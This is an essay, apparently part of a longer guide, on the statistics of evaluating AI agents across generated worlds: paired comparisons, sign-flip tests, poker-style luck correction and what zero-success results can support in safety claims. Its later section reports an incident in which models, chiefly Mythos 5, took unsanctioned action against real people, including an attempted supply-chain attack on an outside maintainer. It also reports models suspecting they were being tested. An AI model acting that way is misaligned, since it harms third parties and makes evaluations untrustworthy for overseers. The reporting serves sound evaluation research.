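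*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends reporting pass@1, pass@*k* and pass^*k* together. In its coding tests, the Devstral-2 model with a simple set of tools solved 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% in all five. The paper calls pass@*k* an optimistic bound and pass^*k* a pessimistic one, but both depend on *k*, because more attempts can only raise pass@*k* and lower pass^*k*. A high pass@*k* is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. The formulas also assume independent attempts, so they don't apply to an agent that keeps notes between attempts.

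### Reporting checklist

A short summary of the ten-world example could read: "The agent succeeded in 13 of 50 runs, five in each of ten randomly drawn worlds. Its average success rate was 26% (95% interval for new worlds: 10% to 52%, beta-binomial model). It never succeeded in five of the ten worlds." The full report should include:

- the number of successes, failures and invalid runs in each world
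- the average of the world rates, along with the raw counts
- the spread across worlds, corrected for luck within them
- a 95% interval, with its method and whether it describes the tested worlds or new ones
- what any "±" measures, and what varied between the results behind it
- an exact interval when there are only a few runs, or when all of them succeed or all fail
- the mean, next to any summary that discards runs
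- the value of *k* for pass@*k* and pass^*k*, and whether the attempts took place in the same world
- a file with one line per run, so that readers can calculate other intervals themselves

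## Comparing two agents on the same worlds

If two agents each play their own randomly drawn worlds, one may score higher only because it drew easier ones. A paired comparison avoids this by running both agents in the same worlds and taking the difference between their scores in each.

### Why shared worlds remove luck

Suppose a new agent plays the ten worlds from the previous section's example, again with five runs in each:

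| World | Old agent | New agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | −20 |
| B | 80% | 100% | +20 |
| C | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| D | 20% | 60% | +40 |
| E | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| F | 0% | 40% | +40 |
| G | 0% | 20% | +20 |
| H | 0% | 20% | +20 |
| I and J | 0% in each | 0% in each | 0 in each |
| Average | 26% | 44% | +18 |

How far the 18 points can be trusted depends on the variance of the difference:

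Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 × Cov(new, old).

The last term is the covariance, which is large when the two agents tend to do well in the same worlds. To calculate it, the tester takes each agent's distance from its own average in each world, multiplies the two distances, adds up the ten products and divides by nine. Here the variances are 1,227 and 1,338 and the covariance is 1,084, all in squared percentage points. If the agents had played separate worlds, the covariance would have been zero. The standard error of the 18-point difference is therefore

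- with separate worlds: √((1,227 + 1,338) / 10) ≈ 16.0 points
- with the same worlds: √((1,227 + 1,338 − 2 × 1,084) / 10) ≈ 6.3 points.

The 95% interval runs from −16 to 52 points in the first case and from 4 to 32 in the second. Without pairing, each agent would need about 65 worlds of its own to match the second interval's precision. A tester who runs both agents in the same worlds but compares their separate intervals loses this added precision.

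Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise advises comparing coding agents item by item. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves for an economic simulation that the reduction in variance depends on the covariance between paired outcomes, so pairing reduces variance only slightly when two agents find different worlds hard.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful, because it cancels much of the uncertainty from the choice of worlds, and luck within each world makes up more of what remains. In the example, that luck alone would give the ten differences a standard deviation of about 23 points, and the observed value is 20. Doubling the runs to ten per world could therefore cut the standard error of the difference by up to 30%, while the old agent's standard error would fall only from 11.6 points to 11.2. So the *EviCraft* design of ten worlds with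 five runs each is much better for comparing two agents than for estimating one agent's success rate.

### EviCraft's estimator

Yi and colleagues use the same calculation for every comparison, whether between two models or between sight-limited and loaded-world runs of one model:

1. Average the five runs in each world, separately for each condition.
2. Subtract one average from the other in each world.
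3. Average the ten differences, giving each world equal weight.

For a score *Y*, *W* worlds, and conditions L (loaded-world) and G (sight-limited), this is

difference = (1/*W*) × Σ (*Ȳ*_w,L − *Ȳ*_w,G),

where *Ȳ* is an average over runs and the sum covers all the worlds *w*.

They compute the interval by applying the world bootstrap to these ten differences, so the two conditions stay paired in every resample. They call two conditions "separated" when the 95% interval excludes zero.

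Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 154.4 of a possible 300 milestone points in sight-limited runs and 198.0 in loaded-world runs. The difference is 43.6 points, with an interval of 36.4 to 50.8. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gained 10.0 points, but its interval of −0.4 to 23.2 includes zero.

### The sign-flip test

Yi and colleagues back up the bootstrap with an exact test. If access to the loaded world had no effect, each world's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so a difference of +40 could just as easily have been −40. The ten differences would then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of signs. The test calculates the average difference for each pattern, and the two-sided p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

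For the old and new agents in the example, 48 of the 1,024 patterns give an average at least 18 points from zero, so the p-value is 48/1,024, or 0.047.

Kimi's score rose in all ten worlds. Only two patterns, all plus and all minus, produce an average that extreme, which gives 2/1,024, or 0.002. No result from ten worlds can give a smaller value. In general, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^*W*:

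| Worlds | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

With only five worlds, the test's p-value stays above the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the new agent wins every run and the old one loses every run. Adding more runs in those five worlds doesn't change this. Ties reduce the number of worlds that count, because flipping the sign of a zero difference has no effect, so six worlds with one tie are no better than five.

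Testers who make many comparisons need even more worlds. Yi and colleagues report 24 of these tests, covering six models, two tasks and two measures per task. A cautious reader might divide the significance threshold by 24, which gives 0.0021. A test needs at least ten worlds to be able to produce a p-value below that. Sixteen of the 24 results meet this stricter threshold.

The test assumes that, without an effect, the differences are symmetric around zero. Rare easy worlds can break this assumption. Suppose a new agent scores 90 points higher than the old one in one world out of ten and 10 points lower in the rest. On average the two are equal (0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). But 35% of ten-world tests contain no easy world, and with enough runs in each world, all ten differences would then be about −10. The test would wrongly favour the old agent, with a p-value of 0.002, and the bootstrap would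 wrongly favour it too.

### MC-EvoBench and the single seed

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a small paired test can depend on one result. This Minecraft benchmark tests whether an agent gets better at a task after practising a related one. Its 80 tasks are arranged in 19 chains, in which later stages usually need items from earlier ones. After each action, a checker compares the game's state with the goal of the current stage, such as holding four oak planks. The run stops at the first stage the agent fails, and the main score is the share of all planned stages that the agent passed.

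First, the researchers measured what agents could do without practice, using 12 chains with 140 stages and three seeds. Three controllers, neural networks that turn short instructions into game actions, passed 7.5% to 8.4% of stages on average. Adding a language model to plan for two of them reduced their averages to between 1.5% and 4.9%. An agent that did nothing scored 1.5%.

In the stage records, each controller had 42 runs that included collecting wood. The agent got as far as planks in 20 to 23 of these, sticks in at most 14, and a crafting table in at most two. A comparison of these agents' total scores therefore mostly measures how well they handle wood, and hardly measures mining or combat.

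The practice experiment used one of the planner-backed agents, a version of JARVIS-1 that keeps written notes on earlier attempts. It had three pairs of tasks:

| Practice task | Test task | Stages | Practice steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch logs and planks | Acacia logs and planks | 2 | 900 |
| Wooden axe | Wooden shovel | 5 | 2,250 |
| Stone pickaxe | Stone shovel | 8 | 3,600 |

After practice, the researchers reset the world and emptied the inventory, so only the notes carried over. The agent then attempted the test task under four conditions: with no practice, after the related practice task, after unrelated collecting tasks, and after the related stages in reverse order. The last two conditions had as many practice steps as the related one, so they show whether any benefit comes from relevant experience or from practice of any kind. Each condition used five matched seeds, and there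 were 60 test runs in total.

| Test task | No practice | Related | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia planks | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wooden shovel | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Stone shovel | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Song and colleagues summarise the benefit as the score after related practice minus the average of the unrelated and reversed scores. For both shovels this comes to zero. For acacia planks it is +0.050, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.723 to +0.823. Here are the five seeds behind that figure, with the average that remains when each one is left out:

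| Seed | Related | Unrelated | Reversed | Gain | Average gain without this seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.00 |

Without seed 1, the gain of 0.050 becomes a loss of 0.19. Because the task has only two stages, a run can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, and one lucky run moves the average a lot. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 1, since every pattern of signs gives an average at least 0.050 from zero. Song and colleagues conclude that related practice brought no stable benefit, though they don't rule out a benefit with a different agent or more practice.

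Each of these seeds sets the random numbers in the agent's software rather than generating the world. All the practice and test runs used world seed 31, which has useful resources near the spawn. The swing from +0.050 to −0.19 therefore reflects luck between runs in a single world. The experiment cannot show whether practice would help more or less in other worlds.

Matching runs by agent seed may not have reduced the variance either. For acacia planks, the covariance between the scores with no practice and with related practice was −0.075, so the variance of the differences was 0.625, compared with the 0.475 expected if the two sets of runs were independent. Five seeds are too few to establish a real negative relationship. More likely, sharing an agent seed has little lasting effect once the agent starts from different notes.

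### Leaving out each world in turn

A tester can apply the same check to any comparison, with worlds or seeds:

1. Calculate the average difference with every world included.
2. Leave out one world, recalculate, and put it back. Repeat for all the others.
3. Report the lowest and highest results, and which world produced each.
4. If the sign changes, inspect the runs in the world responsible and test more worlds before claiming that one agent is better.

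No single world is responsible for the 18-point lead in the example with the old and new agents. Removing any one of worlds C, D and F lowers the lead to 15.6 points, and removing world A raises it to 22.2.

The check does not justify deleting an influential world, which may be a rare easy one that belongs in the average. The check can also miss a problem when two unusual worlds favour the same agent, because leaving out one still keeps the other. Ten worlds form only 45 pairs, so a script can also leave out each pair in turn.

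Researchers who train agents encountered this problem years before language model agents played Minecraft. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained ten copies of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with identical settings but different training seeds. They split the copies into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten copies into two groups of five, so some splits will show a much more convincing difference than others.

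Testers can check their method by comparing an agent with itself. With at least four runs of the agent on each world, they can treat two of those runs as if they came from a second agent and carry out the full comparison. If this often finds a significant difference, something is wrong with the analysis or the test setup.

### When runs in the same world drift apart

Two runs with the same world seed start in the same place, but their random events may soon differ. Suppose a game takes all its random numbers from one sequence. If the new agent swings its sword once more than the old agent, the extra swing uses up a number, and every later event in that run gets a different number from its counterpart. The third blaze might then drop a rod for one agent and nothing for the other. If the game fixes the terrain from the seed alone, the terrain still matches, so pairing runs by seed removes luck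 from the map but not from the drops.

Giving terrain, drops and monsters separate random sequences limits this problem. An extra swing then changes combat rolls but not drops. The seed for NetHack's level generator, described in the first section, does this for dungeon maps. A tester who can modify the game could go further and calculate each random number from the seed and a label such as "drop from third blaze". Both agents' third blazes would then give the same result, and each blaze would still have its normal 50% chance of a drop.

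*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a setup that makes it fairly easy to compare two agents on the same worlds. In one of its test problems, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can open a door or listen for a clue that is right 85% of the time. Each seed fixes the tiger's starting position and the noise at every step, so two agents that both listen at step three get equally reliable clues. The researchers planned 300 paired seeds but could afford only 40 in their main comparison.

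Keeping random events the same for both agents is much harder in an open world. If one agent digs while the other crosses a plain at night, they will meet different monsters however the game draws its random numbers, and an agent that never reaches the Nether will never get any blaze drops. Pairing therefore probably helps more with early goals, such as a first iron tool, than with killing the dragon. A tester can check this by calculating the covariance between the two agents' results separately for each milestone.

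### Duplicate deals and AIVAT

Card players have long controlled for luck in a similar way. In duplicate bridge, several tables play the same deals, and each pair is scored against other pairs that held the same cards. Two poker programs can play each hand twice, swapping cards and seats the second time, so that a strong hand helps each of them once. People would remember the cards, so a match against humans needs a second person to play the swapped hand. Running two Minecraft agents in the same world is similar, except that both start from the same position instead of swapping.

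Duplicate deals still leave plenty of luck in the result, because a hand can develop differently the second time. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. It lost by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per 100 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

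Their method, the action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT), estimates how much each chance event helped a player and subtracts it. For one event, the correction is

expected value before the event − estimated value after it.

A Minecraft example shows why this works. Suppose an agent fights a blaze, which has a 50% chance of dropping a rod. A tester estimates that the agent's chance of finishing the task is 30% if the rod drops and 10% if it doesn't, so the expected chance before the drop is 20%. If the rod drops, the tester subtracts 10 points from the agent's result. If not, the tester adds 10. Over many fights the corrections average zero, so they cannot favour either agent. This remains true even if the 30% and 10% are wrong, as long as the drop rate is 50%. More accurate estimates remove more of the luck, while bad ones can add noise.

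AIVAT applies the same correction to a player's own random choices, if the tester knows the probabilities with which the player makes them. It also averages over the private cards that this player could have held, given how the hand went. The full estimate for a finished hand *z* is

AIVAT(*z*) = Σ π(*z*′) *v*(*z*′) / Σ π(*z*′) + Σ *k_H*(*z*).

In the first part, *z*′ runs over the versions of the hand with different private cards, *v* is the payoff, and π is the probability that chance and the known player would produce that version. The second part adds up the corrections *k_H*, one for each chance event or choice by a known player. Each correction has the form

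*k_H* = Σ_a Σ_h π(*ha*) *u*(*ha*) / Σ_h π(*h*) − Σ_h π(*ho*) *u*(*ho*) / Σ_h π(*ho*),

where *h* runs over the possible situations before the event, *a* over everything that could have happened next, and *o* is what did happen. The function *u* estimates the value of a situation. The first fraction is the expected value before the event and the second is the estimated value after it.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with a program playing against itself:

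| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips won | 25.96 chips | none |
| Correct for chance events only | 21.29 chips | 18% |
| Also average over private cards | 16.07 chips | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 chips | 69% |

The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT worked even better when evaluating another poker program, DeepStack.

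The correction can change which agent appears to have won. Over 10,000 hands, the poker program Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. With AIVAT, the estimate became a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25 (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*). Kim and Sandholm had no access to Pluribus's action probabilities. An earlier method that corrects only for chance events reduced the standard error only to 85.

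### Luck correction in an open world

To use the full method in Minecraft, a tester would need:

- a log of every chance event that matters, with the true probability of each possible outcome
- an estimate of the agent's chance of success from any situation it might reach
- the probability of each action that the agent could have taken.

Drop rates are in the game's files, but the chance that a creeper appears behind an agent depends on light, terrain and where the agent has walked. A language model's action may be a whole program, and a commercial service may not reveal how likely the model was to write it. A tester could still correct for a few important events, such as blaze drops, and leave the rest uncorrected.

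The choice of world is a chance event too, and correcting for it is much easier. Take a simple script and measure its success rate in the test worlds and in a thousand other worlds from the same population. Then calculate

corrected score = agent's score − *c* × (script's rate in the test worlds − script's rate in the population),

where *c* sets the size of the correction. For agent B from the first section, with *c* = 1 and a script that succeeds half the time in the easy tenth of worlds and never elsewhere, the results would be:

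| Easy worlds among the ten | Agent B's expected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 20.5% |

The corrected scores are closer to the true 13.5%, although the script plays far worse than agent B. Setting *c* to 1.7 would bring every row to exactly 13.5%, because agent B scores 85 points higher in easy worlds and the script scores 50 points higher. Kim and Sandholm give the general rule that the best *c* is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the script's score. This choice multiplies the agent's variance by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two scores, so an *r* of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance.

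The script and the value of *c* have to come from earlier runs. Kim and Sandholm showed the danger of doing otherwise by fitting a value function to the same Pluribus hands it was supposed to correct. In one version, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. By choosing other versions, they could make any player appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way. A tester who plans to correct for luck should therefore put the script, the formula and *c* in the file whose hash is published before the test.

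## Using the results in a safety claim

A tester can measure an agent's success rate precisely and still draw the wrong conclusion about safety. Agent B succeeds in 90% of runs in one world out of ten and in 5% of runs in the rest, for an average of 13.5%. A company considering relying on agent B would find that average far too low, and the easy worlds would hardly change its mind, but someone worried that agent B could do something dangerous would care mostly about the easy worlds.

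### Rare successes, rare failures and thresholds

To claim that an agent lacks a dangerous ability, a tester has to rule out even rare successes, because someone misusing the agent can retry, keep the one attempt that works, and choose favourable conditions. If they can recognise an easy world, agent B will succeed 90% of the time on the first attempt and 99% of the time within two.

Rare failures matter more for a claim of reliability. Suppose two agents both succeed in 99% of runs in randomly drawn worlds. Agent C has a 1% chance of failing on each run, whatever the world, while agent D always fails in one world out of a hundred and never fails in the others. A customer who runs agent C a hundred times in one world has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, but a second attempt will usually succeed. A customer who runs agent D in one world has a 99% chance of never seeing a failure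 and a 1% chance of seeing every run fail.

Other decisions depend on whether an agent has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government has promised extra precautions. One lucky success can mislead here, especially if someone picked that run out of many or the agent took a shortcut that a method criterion would reject. Suppose a tester runs an agent once in each of ten randomly drawn worlds and considers two rules for declaring the threshold crossed:

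| Agent's average success rate | Chance of at least 1 success in 10 | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 13.5% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 83% |

The one-success rule makes sense for an ability that would be dangerous even if it rarely worked. It works poorly for an ability that matters only if it is reliable, because agent B would usually pass. The threshold therefore has to specify a success rate and a number of attempts, or two testers could reach opposite verdicts from the same results.

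### Ten attempts in one world or in ten

Retrying helps more in some situations than in others. If agent B makes ten attempts, each in a freshly drawn world, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.865¹⁰ ≈ 0.77, or 77%.

If it makes all ten attempts in one randomly drawn world, the chance is

0.1 × (1 − 0.1¹⁰) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

The fresh worlds correspond to a criminal who uses an agent to attack ten different companies and needs to get into only one. The fixed world corresponds to a spy who wants the files of one particular company. The spy would need 27 attempts to match the criminal's 77% chance of success. Someone who can identify an easy target beforehand is more dangerous than either, because agent B would then succeed on the first attempt nine times out of ten.

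The average success rate alone determines the figure for fresh worlds, but the fixed-world figure also depends on how success varies between worlds. These three agents all average 13.5%:

| Agent | Ten fresh worlds | One fixed world |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% in every world | 77% | 77% |
| Agent B | 77% | 46% |
| 90% in 15% of worlds, 0% elsewhere | 77% | 15% |

To estimate how much danger one persistent attacker poses to one target, a tester needs to run the agent repeatedly in each of many worlds and calculate pass@*k* separately for each world.

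All these figures assume that a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. An agent that keeps notes may improve between attempts. A real target may also notice a failed attempt and strengthen its defences, which would make retries against that target less useful than calculated.

### What zero successes can rule out

Now suppose an agent fails all 50 of its runs. If each run had its own randomly drawn world, the highest plausible success rate is the one at which 50 straight failures would still have a 5% chance:

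(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 5.8%.

This 95% limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% at the upper end, because a lower limit isn't useful for a rate that may be zero. A two-sided 95% interval would have an upper limit of 7.1%.

With five runs in each of ten worlds, the tester has had only ten chances to draw a world that the agent can solve. If *q* is the share of such worlds, then

(1 − *q*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 26%.

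An agent that always succeeds in one world out of ten and never elsewhere has a 35% chance of failing all 50 runs in this design. If each run used a different world, the chance would be 0.5%. The agent's average success rate could be as high as 26% if each world is either always or never solvable for it, but no higher than 5.8% if all worlds are equally hard. A test with no successes can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

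Both limits depend on several assumptions:

- The worlds are a random sample of the population in the claim. If the tester used only hard worlds, the limit applies only to hard worlds.
- Runs in the same world are independent, and no hidden input, such as NetHack's moon, affected all of them.
- Five runs are enough to reveal a world that the agent can solve. If it succeeds only 20% of the time in such worlds, it will fail five times in a row in a third of them, and the limit on their share rises from 26% to 39%.
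- The agent had the tools, time and instructions that a determined user would give it.
- The agent was trying to succeed.

The assumption about tools can easily fail. When DeepSeek v4.1 Flash was limited to what it could see, it failed all 30 runs at the End portal stage of *EviCraft*, which puts an upper limit of 9.5% on its success rate in that world under that condition. When it could read the loaded world, Yi and colleagues recorded 23 successes in 30 runs. Time also matters. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes which tasks it can solve.

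Ruling out rare successes takes a great many runs. If every run fails and each has its own world, the numbers are:

| Upper limit on the success rate | Failed runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At the $520 that the winning Gemini 4 run cost, 299 runs would come to about $155,000 and 29,956 to nearly $16 million.

Safety arguments can need far smaller numbers than these. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The example's main claim is that a company's coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. If the agent did 1,000 tasks in that time, the chance of harm per task would have to be below about 1 in 10 million. Showing this by testing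 alone would take about 30 million independent runs without harm. The example instead relies partly on controls that the company has not yet put in place.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, should change someone's mind about a model. Suppose a dangerous model would respond harmfully to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. The acceptable model is then about 14 times as likely to answer 520 prompts without a harmful response. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean result is very weak evidence. If the dangerous model's rate is below about 1 in 72,000 and the acceptable model's is half that, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not double the odds that the model is acceptable.

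The solution is a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, if a procedure would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% and 0.05% rates. If it would succeed against 90% of both, a failed attempt provides no evidence.

By the same reasoning, a failure in an easy world is stronger evidence that an agent lacks an ability than a failure in a hard one. An agent with agent B's skill fails 10% of its runs in an easy world and 95% in a hard one. If an agent without the ability would fail in both, one failure in an easy world provides about as much evidence as 45 failures in hard worlds. A tester who wants to show that an agent lacks the ability should therefore deliberately include easy worlds and report their results separately from those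 of the random sample. These worlds must still be hard enough that an agent without the ability would fail.

### From one incident to a rate

In July 2026, AISI tested whether agents with internet access could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5, as its developer, Anthropic, confirms in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

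The rate is 21%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. But every run attempted the same challenge, so the interval applies only to that challenge.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted, and published a follow-up investigation in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the run in a simulation without internet access, starting each replay just before a key step with a written summary of the work so far. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model.

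With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays (interval 86% to 100%). When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25, or 12% (interval 3% to 31%).

The replays are most useful for finding causes, because the researchers could change one part of the summary and leave the rest alone. The replay figures are not better estimates of the original 21%, because a replay begins after the model has chosen its target, and a fresh run may never get that far.

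To find out whether the behaviour was peculiar to one situation, Järviniemi and colleagues then used 100 different simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs per scenario | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 3 | 0.3% |
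| Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0% |

Treating all the runs as independent would give an upper limit of 1.0% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of 3.0% for both models on the share of scenarios in which the model would reliably attempt delivery. This limit is far tighter than the 26% from ten worlds because the researchers spread their runs over many scenarios.

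GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 may have scored zero for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 did not go ahead, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. But newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is similarly hard to interpret because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since it reached its text length limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

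The scenarios do not represent ordinary use either. An automated pipeline wrote them with guidance on which situations were likely to provoke the behaviour (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). Mythos 5's 60% is therefore its rate on difficult tests written to provoke the behaviour.

Souly and colleagues also looked separately at the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to take unsanctioned action in early testing. The model took such action in 26 of 50 runs of these scenarios, and in 4 of 49 after the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Choosing the worst scenarios is a sensible way to see whether a precaution works where it is most needed. But 26 out of 50 would be misleading as an overall rate, just as a score from ten hand-picked easy worlds would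 be.

### What official guidance asks for

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of its report AI 800-3. The report makes a distinction similar to the one between tested worlds and all possible worlds. It separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy, because only the generalized figure accounts for the luck of which questions were in the test.

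NIST urges evaluators to specify which measure they are reporting, but lets them choose. Only the generalized measure can support a safety claim about new situations. The report's examples use three fixed question sets, so a tester has to adapt the idea to generated worlds.

NIST's advice on running tests is also voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

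*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more specific advice on repeated runs. It is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. The Network advises evaluators to "run multiple trials per item to reduce uncertainty and quantify sampling variation". It also recommends using diverse items, deciding how many items to use with a power analysis, and using worst-case statistics to assess risk.

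A world is the closest equivalent to a benchmark item in a generated game. The Network gives no rule for dividing a budget between new worlds and repeated runs. It also leaves tests of agents out of the document's scope, although it notes that many of the practices apply to them.

The European Union's rules carry more legal weight. Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by using a code of practice or in another way. The European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models that could pose very large-scale risks, the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits developers in many cases to "at least the state of the art" in assessing and reducing those risks.

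According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to have "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". External validity means that test results also hold in real-world conditions. A score from ten unusually easy worlds would fail that standard, but the standard does not set a minimum number of worlds.

The code also covers how hard a tester must try to bring out a model's abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 as requiring methods that match the "capabilities of potential misuse actors" and the model's expected use. If a likely attacker could make a hundred attempts, a test that allows one would be hard to justify under that wording. The institute's examples of measures are computing power during the test, rate limits, supporting software, tools,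 fine-tuning and prompts. They don't include varying the environment, although a misuser who can choose a favourable target also gains from differences between environments.

Evaluators have begun to turn the code into working documents. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, published a template for company safety frameworks that includes a section on conducting rigorous evaluations. METR notes that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

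AISI's caution about its own clean results is a better guide to good practice than any of these general standards. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models. AISI warned that the results of later, similar tests could not show that models would never undermine safety work, partly because it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have known they were being tested.

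### How much weight a game result deserves

A critic could accept every calculation so far and still argue that game results have almost no place in a safety claim. Killing a dragon in Minecraft harms nobody, and the skills it takes may be useless for anything dangerous. Better sampling doesn't help, because every sampled world is still Minecraft. An agent also has good reason to be ruthless in a game, so its conduct there is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. Even for AISI's simulations, which are much closer to real hacking than any game, Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond cybersecurity challenges.

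The critic is right that a game score alone can't support a direct claim about danger or safety. Kaur compares using one this way to medical trials that measure a stand-in, such as a blood test, instead of the illness. The stand-in is useful only if it predicts the illness in the patients concerned. A game score would likewise need to have predicted performance on the real task across many models. Without that record, a precise score could give false confidence.

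Game results can still weaken particular steps in a safety argument more easily than they can support a claim of safety. Suppose a developer argues that its agent cannot carry out a long attack because agents lose track of any plan that lasts more than an hour. The Gemini 4 team's run undermines that reason, because the agents pursued one goal for 27 hours through 605 deaths. One run is enough to refute a general statement about what agents cannot do. But failure in a game doesn't show that an agent would fail at an attack, because an agent that gets lost looking for diamonds might be good at finding files on a server.

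Games are also a good place to test evaluation methods. A tester can restart a world hundreds of times, check the log against the true state of the game, and discover that ten worlds were too few, without putting anyone at risk. AISI's July test reached real people because it gave agents access to the live internet.

### Minimum conditions for each claim

Every claim needs a stated population of worlds or scenarios, a success criterion and stopping rule that the tester fixed beforehand, and a full list of runs. Further conditions depend on the claim. Any number of worlds given in the table assumes one run per world and a 95% one-sided limit.

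| Claim | Minimum further conditions |
|---|---|
| The agent succeeds in fewer than 1% of worlds drawn at random | No success in 299 worlds; the tools, time and instructions a determined user would have; a check that the agent was trying |
| Nobody could get the agent to succeed | All of the above, with an upper limit low enough for the number of attempts a misuser could make; separate tests in the easiest worlds a misuser could find |
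| The agent fails less than 1% of the time | No failure in 299 worlds, or at most one in 473; the conditions in which people will use it; repeated runs wherever it fails, to see whether retrying helps |
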